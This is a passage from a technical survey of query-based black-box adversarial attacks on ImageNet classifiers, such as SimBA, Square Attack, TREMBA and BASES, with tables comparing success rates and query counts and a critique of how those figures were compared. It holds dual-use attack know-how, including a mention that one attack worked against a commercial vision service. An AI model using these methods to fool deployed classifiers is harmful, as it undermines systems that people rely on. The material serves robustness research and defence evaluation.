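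### SimBA's ImageNet comparison

Guo and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. They allowed 10,000 iterations for untargeted attacks and 30,000 for targeted ones. The table gives success rates, mean query counts and mean L2 norms.

| Attack | Untargeted: success | Queries | L2 | Targeted: success | Queries | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 85.4% | 28,174 | 8.27 | 98.7% | 20,614 | 11.39 |
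| Bandits-TD | 80.5% | 5,251 | 5.00 | – | – | – |
| AutoZOOM (copied) | – | – | – | 100% | 13,525 | 26.74 |
| SimBA | 98.6% | 1,665 | 3.98 | 100% | 7,899 | 9.53 |
| SimBA-DCT | 97.8% | 1,283 | 3.06 | 96.5% | 8,824 | 7.04 |

A few difficult images raise SimBA's means considerably. The median untargeted attack took 944 queries with pixels and 582 with wave patterns. In targeted mode, SimBA-DCT had a lower median than SimBA, 4,854 queries against SimBA's 7,038, even though its mean was higher. Low frequencies evidently speed up most attacks but can make a few fail. They gave no advantage on the small images of CIFAR-10, where SimBA averaged 322 queries and SimBA-DCT 353.

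The comparison with Bandits-TD favours SimBA more than the table suggests. Bandits-TD's L2 norm of exactly 5.00 implies that it ran with a norm limit of 5. SimBA had only its iteration limit, which allows an untargeted perturbation to reach a norm of 0.2 × √10,000 = 20. Under a limit of 5, SimBA would have stopped after 625 accepted steps, and some of its successes would presumably have become failures. The NES results are also odd, because the untargeted attack should be easier than the targeted one but took more queries. Guo and colleagues ran both baselines with default settings, which may not have suited this test.

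Guo and colleagues copied AutoZOOM's result from the original paper instead of rerunning the attack. Tu and colleagues had reported that mean of 13,525 queries for the version with an autoencoder, tested on 50 images against Inception-v3. Guo and colleagues tried SimBA on several networks and found Inception-v3 noticeably harder to attack than ResNet-50. Some of SimBA's 42% reduction in queries relative to AutoZOOM is therefore probably due to ResNet-50 being easier to attack.

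AutoZOOM's norm of 26.74 is even less reliable. Tu and colleagues reported a distortion per pixel of 0.000136, and multiplying this by 196,608, the number of values in a 256 × 256 colour image, gives 26.74. But Inception-v3's input has 268,203 values. The multiplication also assumes that Tu and colleagues divided the norm itself by the number of values. If they divided the squared norm, which is what their attack minimises, AutoZOOM's norm would be about √(0.000136 × 268,203) = 6.0, smaller than that of either version of SimBA. This seems more likely, because the same calculation turns ZOO's distortion of 0.0000425 into a norm of 3.4, close to the 3.425 that Chen and colleagues measured for the bagel photograph. Assuming they divided the norm itself gives 11.4. One photograph isn't enough to be sure, but the table is not good evidence that SimBA makes smaller changes than AutoZOOM.

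SimBA also worked against a commercial service, Google Cloud Vision.

### Parsimonious: flipping blocks between two limits

Moon and colleagues' attack, usually called Parsimonious, searches only the corners of the L∞ region, where every value is ε above or ε below the original. It has to choose which values to raise. It works on a 256 × 256 grid, which it enlarges to Inception-v3's 299 × 299 pixels, and divides the grid into 32 × 32 blocks. Across three colour channels, there are 8 × 8 × 3 = 192 blocks.

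All blocks start at −ε. The attack measures how much the loss would fall if it flipped each block to +ε, which takes one query per block, and then flips the block with the largest gain. This flip may change the gains of the other blocks, but measuring them all again would take many more queries. Parsimonious therefore assumes diminishing returns, meaning that flipping a block never helps more after other flips than it did before them.

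Suppose flipping blocks A, B and C would lower the loss by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The attack flips A and then measures B again, whose gain has dropped to 0.3. C's gain was 0.1 and, by assumption, can't have risen, so the attack flips B without querying C again. Once no remaining flip would lower the loss, the attack checks whether returning any flipped block to −ε would. It then splits each block into four and repeats the process.

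Measuring all the blocks before changing any would delay the first improvement, so the attack works through them in batches of 64.

Functions with diminishing returns are called submodular, and a full search of this kind is guaranteed to reach at least a third of their maximum value. A classifier's loss isn't strictly submodular. Moon and colleagues give an example with two values in which flipping the second gains 0.57 on its own but 1.43 after the first has been flipped. They prove a weaker guarantee that depends on how far the loss departs from submodularity. In practice, their attack makes only one pass at each block size and stops as soon as the label changes, so the experiments are better evidence of its effectiveness than the theory.

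### Parsimonious against Bandits-TD

The untargeted test attacked Inception-v3 on 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images, with an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. Moon and colleagues report two sets of figures for Bandits-TD. One comes from *Prior Convictions*, by Ilyas and colleagues, and the other from Moon and colleagues' own run, which used updated settings that Ilyas and colleagues supplied. The last column covers only the images on which NES also succeeded.

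| Attack | Success | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean, images NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits-TD, copied | 95.4% | 1,117 | – | 703 |
| Bandits-TD, rerun | 94.9% | 1,030 | 286 | 603 |
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 722 | 237 | 376 |

Parsimonious used 30% fewer queries on average than the rerun of Bandits-TD and 35% fewer than the copied Bandits-TD figure. It failed on 1.5% of the images, less than a third as many as Bandits-TD. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the means become about 860 for Parsimonious and 1,490 for the rerun of Bandits-TD. The rerun is close to the published result, so poor tuning of Bandits-TD probably doesn't explain the difference.

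The median of 237 queries also shows that a coarse perturbation can be enough. Testing each of the 192 initial blocks once takes 192 queries, so many attacks succeeded during the first pass or soon after it. Moon and colleagues confirm that the attack rarely reached the smallest blocks.

With tighter norm limits, Parsimonious gained a larger lead over Bandits-TD in success rate, but the gap in queries shrank. At a limit of 0.01, Parsimonious succeeded on 81.3% of the images and Bandits-TD on 72.4%, but Parsimonious used only 8% fewer queries on average (2,141 against 2,318). Those averages cover different sets of images. On the images that NES also solved, Parsimonious still used 19% fewer queries.

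A targeted test with 1,000 images and a budget of 100,000 queries gave a clearer result. Parsimonious succeeded on 99.9% of the images with a mean of 7,485 queries, compared with 99.7% and 16,284 queries for NES, and 92.3% and 26,421 queries for Bandits-TD. *Prior Convictions* had not tested targeted attacks, so Moon and colleagues had to find the Bandits-TD settings themselves, and other settings might have worked better.

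### Square Attack: random squares

*Square Attack* (2019) replaces this careful selection with random proposals. In its L∞ version the perturbation is again at a corner of the allowed region, and an untargeted attack goes through these steps:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe, raise or lower each colour channel by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random and set the whole square to that change from the original.
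3. Send the result. Keep the square if the margin loss has fallen, and otherwise restore what was there.
4. Repeat with new squares, which become smaller according to a fixed schedule.

If a pixel's original red value is 0.60, the limit is 0.05 and its stripe raised red, the value is now 0.65. A new square that raises red leaves it there, while one that lowers red changes it to 0.55. That difference of 0.10 is about 25 steps on the 0–255 scale, so rounding to 8 bits hardly affects it. At the start, about half the values in a square already have the chosen sign, so a proposal usually changes only part of the square.

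The schedule starts with large squares because they can change the loss substantially while most signs are still random. Later, a large square would probably overwrite parts of the perturbation that already work, so smaller squares are more likely to help. A square that covers 5% of an Inception-v3 image is 67 pixels wide, and after its area has been halved five times, it is 12 pixels wide.

The squares in Square Attack can overlap and their positions do not follow a grid, so the attack can build irregular shapes that Parsimonious could produce only after splitting its blocks. Each proposal takes just one query, and the attack keeps no record of earlier gains, but it may propose almost the same unhelpful square twice. The L2 version is more complicated because it has to remove some of the perturbation from one part of the image before adding more elsewhere, to keep the norm within the limit.

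In the version of *Square Attack* published at the European Conference on Computer Vision, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) compare the attack with SignHunter in untargeted L∞ attacks on several ImageNet networks. Square Attack reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 3. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly had measured a mean of 579 queries for SignHunter on Inception-v3, so a similar reduction there would put Square Attack at roughly 190 to 320. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report higher success rates than earlier attacks and describe the advantage as greatest in the untargeted setting.

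Square Attack chooses its changes at random, so it is striking that it did better than SignHunter with less bookkeeping. SignHunter tests blocks in a fixed order, and Parsimonious ranks them by their measured gains. The shape of the proposed changes probably matters more than the method of choosing among them. SignHunter's blocks are consecutive stretches of a list of values, whereas a square groups pixels that are neighbours in both directions.

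### A black-box attack in a white-box test

Square Attack became widely used to test defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined it with three white-box attacks in a suite called AutoAttack. Two of these are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically and use different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Square Attack runs once per image with a budget of 5,000 queries. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

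A black-box attack can be useful even to someone who can compute exact gradients for their own network. Some defences make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial images, an effect known as gradient masking. For example, the loss may be almost flat close to the image but drop farther from it. A white-box attack then fails and the network looks secure. Square Attack makes large changes and uses only the resulting scores, so a misleading gradient doesn't affect it.

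The next table shows the accuracy of three of the defended networks under each attack, in per cent. Lower figures mean a stronger attack.

| Network | No attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
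| MNIST, Madry and colleagues | 98.53 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

On the ImageNet network, Square Attack was clearly the weakest of the four attacks and contributed almost nothing to the combined result. On the CIFAR-10 network, FAB failed completely, while Square Attack reduced accuracy well below the level that either version of PGD reached. The defence's developers had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. Square Attack also achieved or tied for the lowest accuracy on all nine MNIST networks.

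Square Attack alone reduced accuracy below what the original papers reported on 17 of 49 defended networks, and the full suite did so on 48. On one network, Square Attack did about 70 percentage points worse than the best attack. The reason to include it is therefore that it fails on different networks from the white-box attacks. Croce and Hein tested only two ImageNet networks, one for each norm, so the ImageNet evidence is thin.

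They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences but did not claim it was the strongest possible attack. By 2022 it had become a standard measure. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard that used AutoAttack to assess more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard also listed the best known result for each model, since other attacks sometimes do better than AutoAttack.

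### Genetic search and Bayesian optimisation

In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), three of whom co-wrote ZOO, start with six copies of the original image and add different random noise to each, within an L∞ limit. They score every copy by how far the target class leads the other classes. The best copy goes unchanged into the next round, and mixtures of two high-scoring copies, with a little new noise, replace the others. To make this practical on ImageNet, they search over a small grid of noise, enlarge it as AutoZOOM does, and reduce the amount of new noise when progress stalls. With these additions, GenAttack succeeded in all 100 targeted attacks on Inception-v3 at a limit of 0.05, with a median of 11,081 queries, against 97,493 without them. The paper lists medians of 13,099 for AutoZOOM and 14,737 for NES, but AutoZOOM had no L∞ limit and changed some values by as much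 as 0.75. When the network first removed three bits from each pixel value, GenAttack still succeeded on 95% of the images, while ZOO, which relies on tiny test changes, succeeded on 8%.

Bayesian optimisation is meant for budgets of about 200 queries. The attacker fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to all the losses measured so far. The model predicts the loss for any untried perturbation and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction, and the attacker next queries a perturbation that has a good chance of improving on the best result. Each query provides more useful information than it would in a search that only keeps or rejects changes, because failed attempts also improve the model. But these models work poorly with thousands of variables, so the attacks search over a small grid and enlarge it. The computation for a standard Gaussian process also grows with the cube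 of the number of measurements, so fitting it to 10,000 queries takes 125,000 times as much work as fitting it to 200. The method is therefore most useful when queries are very expensive or the service allows only a few. Even then, simpler searches are competitive in untargeted attacks, since half of Parsimonious's successful attacks on Inception-v3 took no more than 237 queries.

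## Adding a surrogate model to the queries

The attacks described so far start each image with little or no information about the target model's gradient. An attacker who has a similar classifier can compute that classifier's gradient by backpropagation, without querying the target. Chen and colleagues' main objection to surrogates on ImageNet was that they were hard to train, but that objection is now much weaker. When Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) wrote *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, the software library Torchvision offered 56 classifiers already trained on ImageNet.

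The surrogate doesn't have to be very good. On an Inception-v3 image, a random direction captures on average 1/268,203 of the squared length of the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient at an angle of 84° to the target's, with a cosine of only 0.1, would still capture 0.1², or 1%, of the squared length. An attacker would need about 2,700 random directions to do as well.

A surrogate alone is unreliable. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizable Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Meta Learning*, built untargeted adversarial images against a ResNet-50 and sent them unchanged to Inception-v3, which misclassified only 15.7%. The attacks in this section therefore use the target's scores to correct the surrogate's errors.

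### P-RGF: tilting the random directions

P-RGF, short for "prior-guided random gradient-free", estimates the gradient from random directions, as AutoZOOM does, but tilts them towards the surrogate's gradient. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, write the estimate as

ĝ = (1/q) · Σ ( f(x + σu_i) − f(x) ) / σ · u_i

u_i = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r_i

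Here v is the surrogate's gradient, scaled to length 1, and r_i is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. The weight λ sets how far each query direction tilts toward v. At λ = 0 the attack does not use the surrogate's gradient, and at λ = 1 it uses only that gradient.

The best weight depends on the number of pixel values D, the number of directions q, and the cosine α between the surrogate's gradient and the true one. Cheng and colleagues look for the λ that minimises the expected squared error of the estimate, once the estimate has its best possible scale. They find

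- λ = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(D + 2q − 2)
- λ = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2)
- λ = (1 − α²)(α²(D + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²Dq − α⁴D(D + 2q − 2) − 1) in between

For a full Inception-v3 image and the paper's q of 50, the two limits correspond to cosines of about 0.002 and 0.019. Above 0.019, the attack uses the surrogate's gradient directly and skips the 50 queries. At a cosine of 0.01, the formula gives λ = 0.013, and the estimate captures about 0.021% of the gradient's squared length, compared with 0.019% for 50 untilted directions and 0.010% for the surrogate alone.

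An appendix describes a simpler alternative, averaging the surrogate's gradient with an ordinary random-direction estimate. In the same example, the paper's error formula gives about 0.028% for the best average, so averaging is a more efficient way to use a weak surrogate than tilting the directions.

The attacker doesn't know α, but estimating it is cheap. One extra query gives the slope along v. Dividing this by the length of the whole gradient gives α, and the attack estimates that length from the slopes along ten random directions:

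‖∇f‖ ≈ √( (D/10) · Σ s_j² )

The length changes slowly, so the attack measures it only once every ten steps.

Cheng and colleagues tested P-RGF on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate. The attacks were untargeted and limited to 10,000 queries, with an L2 limit of √(0.001·D), or about 16 for Inception-v3. *Prior Convictions* used an L2 limit of 5, so its query counts are not comparable. The table gives success rates, with the mean number of queries for successful attacks in brackets. The versions with tiles change neighbouring pixels together, as Bandits-TD does.

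| Attack | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 97.7% (1,309) | 99.8% (749) | 99.6% (673) |
| P-RGF | 98.1% (745) | 99.6% (331) | 99.6% (265) |
| Random directions, tiles | 99.1% (910) | 100.0% (372) | 99.7% (429) |
| P-RGF, tiles | 99.1% (649) | 99.8% (250) | 99.6% (232) |

Without tiles, the surrogate reduced the number of queries by 61% on ResNet-50, which belongs to the same family as the surrogate, and by 43% on Inception-v3. With tiles, the reductions were 46% and 29%. Part of the surrogate's benefit evidently comes from changing neighbouring pixels together, which an attacker can do without a surrogate.

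Recalculating the weight λ during the attack also reduced the mean number of queries on Inception-v3, from 1,021 with λ fixed at 0.05 to 745. The surrogate's gradient was most useful at the start and became less useful as the image changed, so the best λ fell.

Subspace Attack uses surrogate gradients more restrictively than P-RGF does. According to *BlackboxBench* (2023), it uses them to choose a smaller space and searches only there. P-RGF can still move in any direction if the surrogate is wrong.

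### TREMBA: a search space that a surrogate has shaped

An attacker can also build an adversarial image on the surrogate and start a query attack from it. Suya, Chi and colleagues introduced hybrid batch attacks in 2019, and Cai and colleagues describe these as among the earliest methods of this kind. Huang and Zhang (2019) found in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* that such a start nearly halved NES's mean query count on one target model but reduced it by only 9% on another.

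Huang and Zhang's own attack, TREMBA, uses surrogates to decide which perturbations the search can produce at all. It trains a generator with two halves. The encoder E compresses a photograph into a list z of 1,568 numbers, and the decoder G turns the list into a perturbation:

δ = ε · tanh( G(z) )

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, the perturbation stays within the L∞ limit. During training, which takes no queries to the target model, the attacker adjusts both halves until the perturbations fool the surrogates by a wide margin.

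The attack on a new photograph x starts from z = E(x). It then uses NES to search over the 1,568 numbers in z instead of the pixel values, with 20 test images per step. The decoder has learned to generate patterns that tend to fool classifiers, so even a random change to z produces a plausible candidate. When the target class was "tench", a fish, the perturbations contained shapes like fish scales.

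For ImageNet, Huang and Zhang trained the generator using 49,000 images and four surrogates: VGG-16, ResNet-18, SqueezeNet and GoogLeNet. The next table shows attacks that targeted "tench" with a norm limit of 0.03125 and a budget of 50,000 queries. If an attack's success rate is below the best in its column, the mean in brackets counts the difference as failures that used the whole budget.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-34 | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
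|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 94.9% (12,283) | 93.9% (14,418) | 95.7% (12,538) | 97.8% (10,276) |
| NES, surrogate start | 96.3% (6,854) | 96.0% (8,737) | 96.6% (8,627) | 98.0% (9,375) |
| TREMBA | 98.5% (853) | 96.4% (1,206) | 98.5% (1,124) | 99.2% (1,210) |

In untargeted attacks on the same four networks, TREMBA succeeded every time and needed about an eighth to a fourteenth as many queries as NES. It averaged 61 to 183 queries, compared with 872 to 1,255 for NES.

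The drawback is that each target class requires its own generator, so an attacker who wants to choose freely among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have to train 1,000 generators beforehand. Huang and Zhang suggest that a single generator that takes the class as input might solve this, but they did not build one.

### BASES: searching over twenty weights

BASES, the attack by Cai and colleagues, reduces the search to one number per surrogate. It holds N surrogates and gives each a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. For any set of weights, it computes a perturbation by running a white-box attack on the weighted sum of the surrogates' losses:

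minimise Σ w_i · L_i(x + δ) such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Give all surrogates equal weight, compute the perturbation and send the image to the target model.
2. If this fails, pick one surrogate. Compute one perturbation with its weight slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered, and send both images.
3. Keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the target model, and go on to the next surrogate.

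With 20 surrogates, each weight starts at 0.05 and moves by 0.005 at a time. This is ZOO's coordinate search with 20 values instead of 268,203. Cai and colleagues also tried updating the weights with the target's exact gradient, which a real attacker wouldn't have, but this worked no better.

The BASES experiments used 1,000 images with prescribed target classes, a norm limit of 16/255 (about 0.063) and at most 50 queries per image. BASES succeeded on 95.9% of images against VGG-19, with a mean of 3.0 queries. It succeeded on 99.4% against DenseNet-121 and 99.7% against ResNeXt-50, with a mean of 1.8 queries for each.

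With so few queries, the attack's success must come mostly from the surrogates. The first image, with equal weights, already fooled DenseNet-121 in 75.5% of cases. The ensemble contained close relatives of every target: VGG-13 and VGG-16 for VGG-19, two larger DenseNets for DenseNet-121, and ResNeXt-101 for ResNeXt-50. The norm limit was also twice TREMBA's.

The search over weights still contributes a lot, raising the success rate on VGG-19 from 54% at the first query to 96% in a test with 100 images. Cai and colleagues also built a hybrid attack that began with the same equal-weight image and, if this failed, continued with Square Attack for up to 500 queries. The hybrid reached only 83.8% on DenseNet-121, so when a good ensemble is available and few queries are allowed, changing the ensemble's weights works better than changing pixels.

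BASES uses more computation to reduce the number of queries. Preparing one query with 20 surrogates took about 18 seconds on a consumer GPU, so an attack that uses all 50 queries takes about 15 minutes. Using four surrogates reduced the preparation time to 2.4 seconds per query but made the attack noticeably weaker.

### MCG: learning from one image to the next

The other attacks start over with each image, even if the attacker has already sent the target model thousands of queries. MCG (meta conditional generator) reuses the model's answers from earlier attacks. Yin and colleagues designed it to supply a starting point for an existing attack, such as Square Attack.

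Its generator turns a photograph and random noise into a perturbation, so it can produce many different perturbations for the same photograph. Yin and colleagues first train it on a surrogate so that it will adapt quickly. They make copies of the generator and train each one for four steps on a different photograph. They then move the original generator towards the average of the copies, and repeat.

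When the attack on the target model begins, MCG goes through three steps for each new photograph:

1. It adjusts the last three layers of the surrogate so that its scores match those the target model gave in earlier attacks.
2. It trains the generator for a few steps on the new photograph, using the adjusted surrogate.
3. It draws a perturbation from the generator and passes it to the query attack, then saves the target's answers for later photographs.

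CG-Attack samples perturbations from the same type of generator, also trained on a surrogate. Adding MCG to CG-Attack raised its untargeted success rate on Wide ResNet-50 from 89.6% to 99.2%.

Yin and colleagues ran their ImageNet tests with a ResNet-50 surrogate, an L∞ limit of 0.05 and a budget of 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks on Inception-v3, Square Attack alone succeeded on 99.0% of the images with a mean of 1,789 queries. Adding MCG raised the success rate to 99.7% and cut the mean by 19%, to 1,455 queries. This gain is modest compared with TREMBA's over NES, partly because Square Attack is much stronger than NES.

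### When the surrogate and the target differ

The next table shows how the benefit changes with the target model in the same tests. It covers untargeted attacks, again with mean queries in brackets. The last two target models had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial images with the correct labels. "Free" and "fast" are two versions of that training.

| Target model | Square Attack alone | With MCG | Queries saved |
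|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 100% (83) | 100% (25) | 70% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 100% (136) | 100% (60) | 56% |
| Inception-v3 | 99.4% (211) | 100% (124) | 41% |
| ResNet-50, "free" | 91.4% (871) | 91.4% (725) | 17% |
| ResNet-50, "fast" | 92.4% (941) | 92.4% (865) | 8% |

The surrogate helped least against the two adversarially trained networks, even though both have the same architecture as the surrogate. Yin and colleagues explain that adversarial training moves the boundaries between classes, so perturbations that cross the surrogate's boundary are less likely to cross the target's. With SignHunter, MCG reduced the success rate on the "free" network from 88.2% to 86.5%.

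A surrogate is more useful if its training was similar to the target's. Huang and Zhang attacked a defended ImageNet network, ResNeXt-101, with a generator trained on a defended ResNet-152. With a norm limit of 0.03125 and 50,000 queries, TREMBA succeeded in 49.6% of untargeted attacks, compared with 29.7% for NES. However, the attacker would have to know or guess how the developers trained the target, and have a comparable network.

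A poor surrogate hurts an attack most when the attack can't search beyond what it learned from that surrogate. Yin and colleagues retrained TREMBA with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. Its targeted success rate was 91.1% on VGG-16 but only 13.3% on Inception-v3, where Square Attack without any surrogate had reached 99.0% under the same limits. TREMBA can produce only the perturbations its decoder can generate, whereas Square Attack with MCG can overwrite a bad starting point, though this uses some queries.

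BASES has a similar restriction. Cai and colleagues saved the sequence of perturbations that BASES produced while attacking VGG-19 and tried it on other networks. The perturbations fooled most of these networks almost every time, but they fooled ViT-L-16, a large vision transformer, only 63% of the time. Vision transformers process images very differently from the convolutional networks that made up most of the ensemble. The test probably understates how well BASES could do against ViT-L-16, because BASES never adjusted the ensemble weights using that network's scores.

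Training on the same data does not remove the problem. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* includes a small artificial test in which a linear surrogate and a more flexible target model learned from the same distribution of points. Moving points along the surrogate's gradient took them across the surrogate's boundary but often not across the target's, so the attack fooled the target in only 29 of 100 runs.

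A surrogate can help even if it wasn't trained on the target's classes, though it helps less. On small images, Yin and colleagues trained the surrogate and generator on CIFAR-10 and attacked networks trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. MCG cut Square Attack's queries by 38–57%, compared with 82–83% when the target was also trained on CIFAR-10. The two datasets contain similar kinds of photographs, so this doesn't show that a surrogate would help against a classifier of very different images, such as medical scans.

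### What the attacker needs beforehand

The ImageNet results for all four methods come from surrogates trained on the same 1,000 classes as the target model, generally with the same images. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) includes a shared task in its definition of a transfer attack. Assuming a shared task is reasonable for a product built on a public ImageNet model, but much less so for a company that has trained a classifier on its own photographs and categories. The attacker may then find no suitable model to download and would have to go back to building one from the target's outputs.

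Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that using the target's training data, or even knowing how many classes it has, violates the black-box assumption. They studied single perturbations meant to work on many images, and found that this prior knowledge inflates estimates of how well such attacks transfer. P-RGF and BASES benefit from the same knowledge, though the finding doesn't show how much it inflates their results.

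AutoZOOM's autoencoder also used outside data, but assumed much less because its training involved no classifier. TREMBA's generator has a similar structure, but it is trained to produce perturbations that fool classifiers. Huang and Zhang's tests suggest that this is the important difference, and that a small search space isn't enough. When they shrank the autoencoder's code to 512 numbers, AutoZOOM's untargeted success rates fell from 94–96% to 64–72%. MCG is closer to AutoZOOM in one respect, since Yin and colleagues also trained their generator on images from the ten classes they attacked.

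An attacker with a suitable surrogate can therefore avoid a large share of the queries, and nearly all of them when the target is an undefended public architecture. The query count leaves out the labelled images and computation used to train the surrogates, which the attacker must supply unless trained surrogates are available to download.

Newer attacks make similar assumptions. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes two of them, DifAttack and AdvFlow. DifAttack trains an autoencoder on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that make an image adversarial from those that determine its appearance, then uses its queries to change only the adversarial features. AdvFlow starts from a generative model of images instead of a surrogate classifier. The paper notes that many such attacks still need a surrogate that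 transfers well or additional training for the attack itself.

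## How query counts and success rates were compared on ImageNet

Published averages for attacks on ImageNet classifiers range from 3 queries per image for BASES to 2.2 million for ZOO. Much of that difference is real progress, but researchers also used different target models, images, norm limits and query budgets, and they did not all count failed attacks the same way.

### Results from the original papers

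The next table gives results published by each attack's developers, except for Square Attack, whose row comes from tests that Yin and colleagues ran for MCG. The means generally cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | Target model | Images | Goal | Norm and limit | Query budget | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | Inception-v3 | up to 150 | untargeted | L2, minimised | 384,000 | 88.9% | – |
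| AutoZOOM, resizer (2018) | Inception-v3 | 50 | targeted | L2, minimised | 200,000 | 100% | 14,229 |
| NES (2018) | Inception-v3 | 1,000 | targeted | L∞, 0.05 | 1,000,000 | 99.2% | 11,550 (median) |
| Bandits-TD (2018) | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | untargeted | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 95.4% | 1,117 |
| Bandits-TD (2018) | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | untargeted | L2, 5 | 10,000 | 84.5% | 1,858 |
| SignHunter (2019) | Inception-v3 | 1,000 | untargeted | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 98% | 579 |
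| SignHunter (2019) | Inception-v3 | 1,000 | untargeted | L2, 5 | 10,000 | 77% | 1,986 |
| Parsimonious (2019) | Inception-v3 | 10,000 | untargeted | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 98.5% | 722 |
| Parsimonious (2019) | Inception-v3 | 1,000 | targeted | L∞, 0.05 | 100,000 | 99.9% | 7,485 |
| SimBA (2019) | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | untargeted | L2, no fixed limit | 10,000 iterations | 98.6% | 1,665 |
| SimBA (2019) | ResNet-50 | 1,000 | targeted | L2, no fixed limit | 30,000 iterations | 100% | 7,899 |
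| Square Attack (2019) | Inception-v3 | from ten classes | untargeted | L∞, 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.4% | 211 |
| P-RGF (2019), with surrogate | Inception-v3 | 1,000 | untargeted | L2, about 16 | 10,000 | 98.1% | 745 |
| TREMBA (2019), with surrogates | VGG-19 | – | targeted | L∞, 0.031 | 50,000 | 98.5% | 853 |
| BASES (2022), with surrogates | VGG-19 | 1,000 | targeted | L∞, 0.063 | 50 | 95.9% | 3.0 |

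The untargeted L∞ results for Bandits-TD, SignHunter, Parsimonious and Square Attack are the most comparable, because they share a target model, norm limit and query budget. If each failure counts as 10,000 queries, the mean query counts are about 270 for Square Attack, 800 for SignHunter, 860 for Parsimonious and 1,500 for Bandits-TD. Square Attack clearly did best and Bandits-TD worst. SignHunter and Parsimonious are too close to rank, because Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly give SignHunter's success rate only to the nearest per cent, and a change of half a percentage point shifts its mean by almost 50 queries. The images also differed, and images from ten classes may be easier or harder to attack than images from all 1,000.

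Bandits-TD and SignHunter also share an L2 limit of 5, and Bandits-TD does better at that limit. Neither result is much help in judging P-RGF, whose limit was about three times as large, or SimBA, which had no fixed limit. SimBA's query budget is also larger than its number of iterations, because an iteration can take two queries.

The targeted attacks by NES and Parsimonious used the same target model and norm limit, but NES had ten times the query budget, and its developers reported a median instead of a mean. Moon and colleagues ran NES with the smaller budget and found a mean of 16,284 queries, more than twice that of Parsimonious. AutoZOOM's figure of 14,229 is not directly comparable with these two means because AutoZOOM had no norm limit and minimised a different norm.

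ZOO's row isn't comparable even with AutoZOOM's, because one attack was untargeted and the other targeted. Tu and colleagues ran both attacks on the same task and found that AutoZOOM needed about 156 times fewer queries than ZOO. BASES needed the fewest queries by far, but it started with 20 trained surrogates and had the largest L∞ limit in the table.

### Averages over successful attacks

Even with identical settings, the usual average can rank two attacks in the wrong order. Suppose attacks A and B each try the same 100 images, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. A succeeds on 60 images, using 200 queries on each. B succeeds on the same 60, also using 200 queries on each, and on 30 more using 3,000 queries on each. B therefore matches A on 70 images (including ten on which both fail) and beats it on the other 30.

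| Measure | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 200 | 1,133 |
| Mean queries, failures counted at the full budget | 4,120 | 2,020 |
| Mean queries on images that both solved | 200 | 200 |
| Median queries, all images | 200 | 200 |

The mean over successes makes A look more than five times as efficient. B's mean is higher only because it includes 30 difficult images that A's leaves out. To include the failures, let p be the success rate, m the mean over successes and Q the budget. The mean over all images is then

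p · m + (1 − p) · Q

For A this is 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,120. For B it is 0.9 × 1,133 + 0.1 × 10,000 ≈ 2,020, so B now does better.

The simpler average still ranks two attacks correctly when one has both the higher success rate and the lower mean over successes, because by the formula that attack also has the lower mean over all images. Andriushchenko and colleagues plot only successful attacks when they compare Square Attack with other methods on three ImageNet models. They also report higher success rates for Square Attack, so it would still lead if they included the failures.

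Counting failures at the full budget also has a drawback, because the result depends heavily on the budget the researchers chose. If they raised it to 100,000 queries and neither attack solved any more images, the means would become 40,120 for A and 11,020 for B, and B's advantage would grow from a factor of 2.0 to 3.6. If they lowered it to 1,000, B would run out of queries on the 30 difficult images, and both attacks would average 520.

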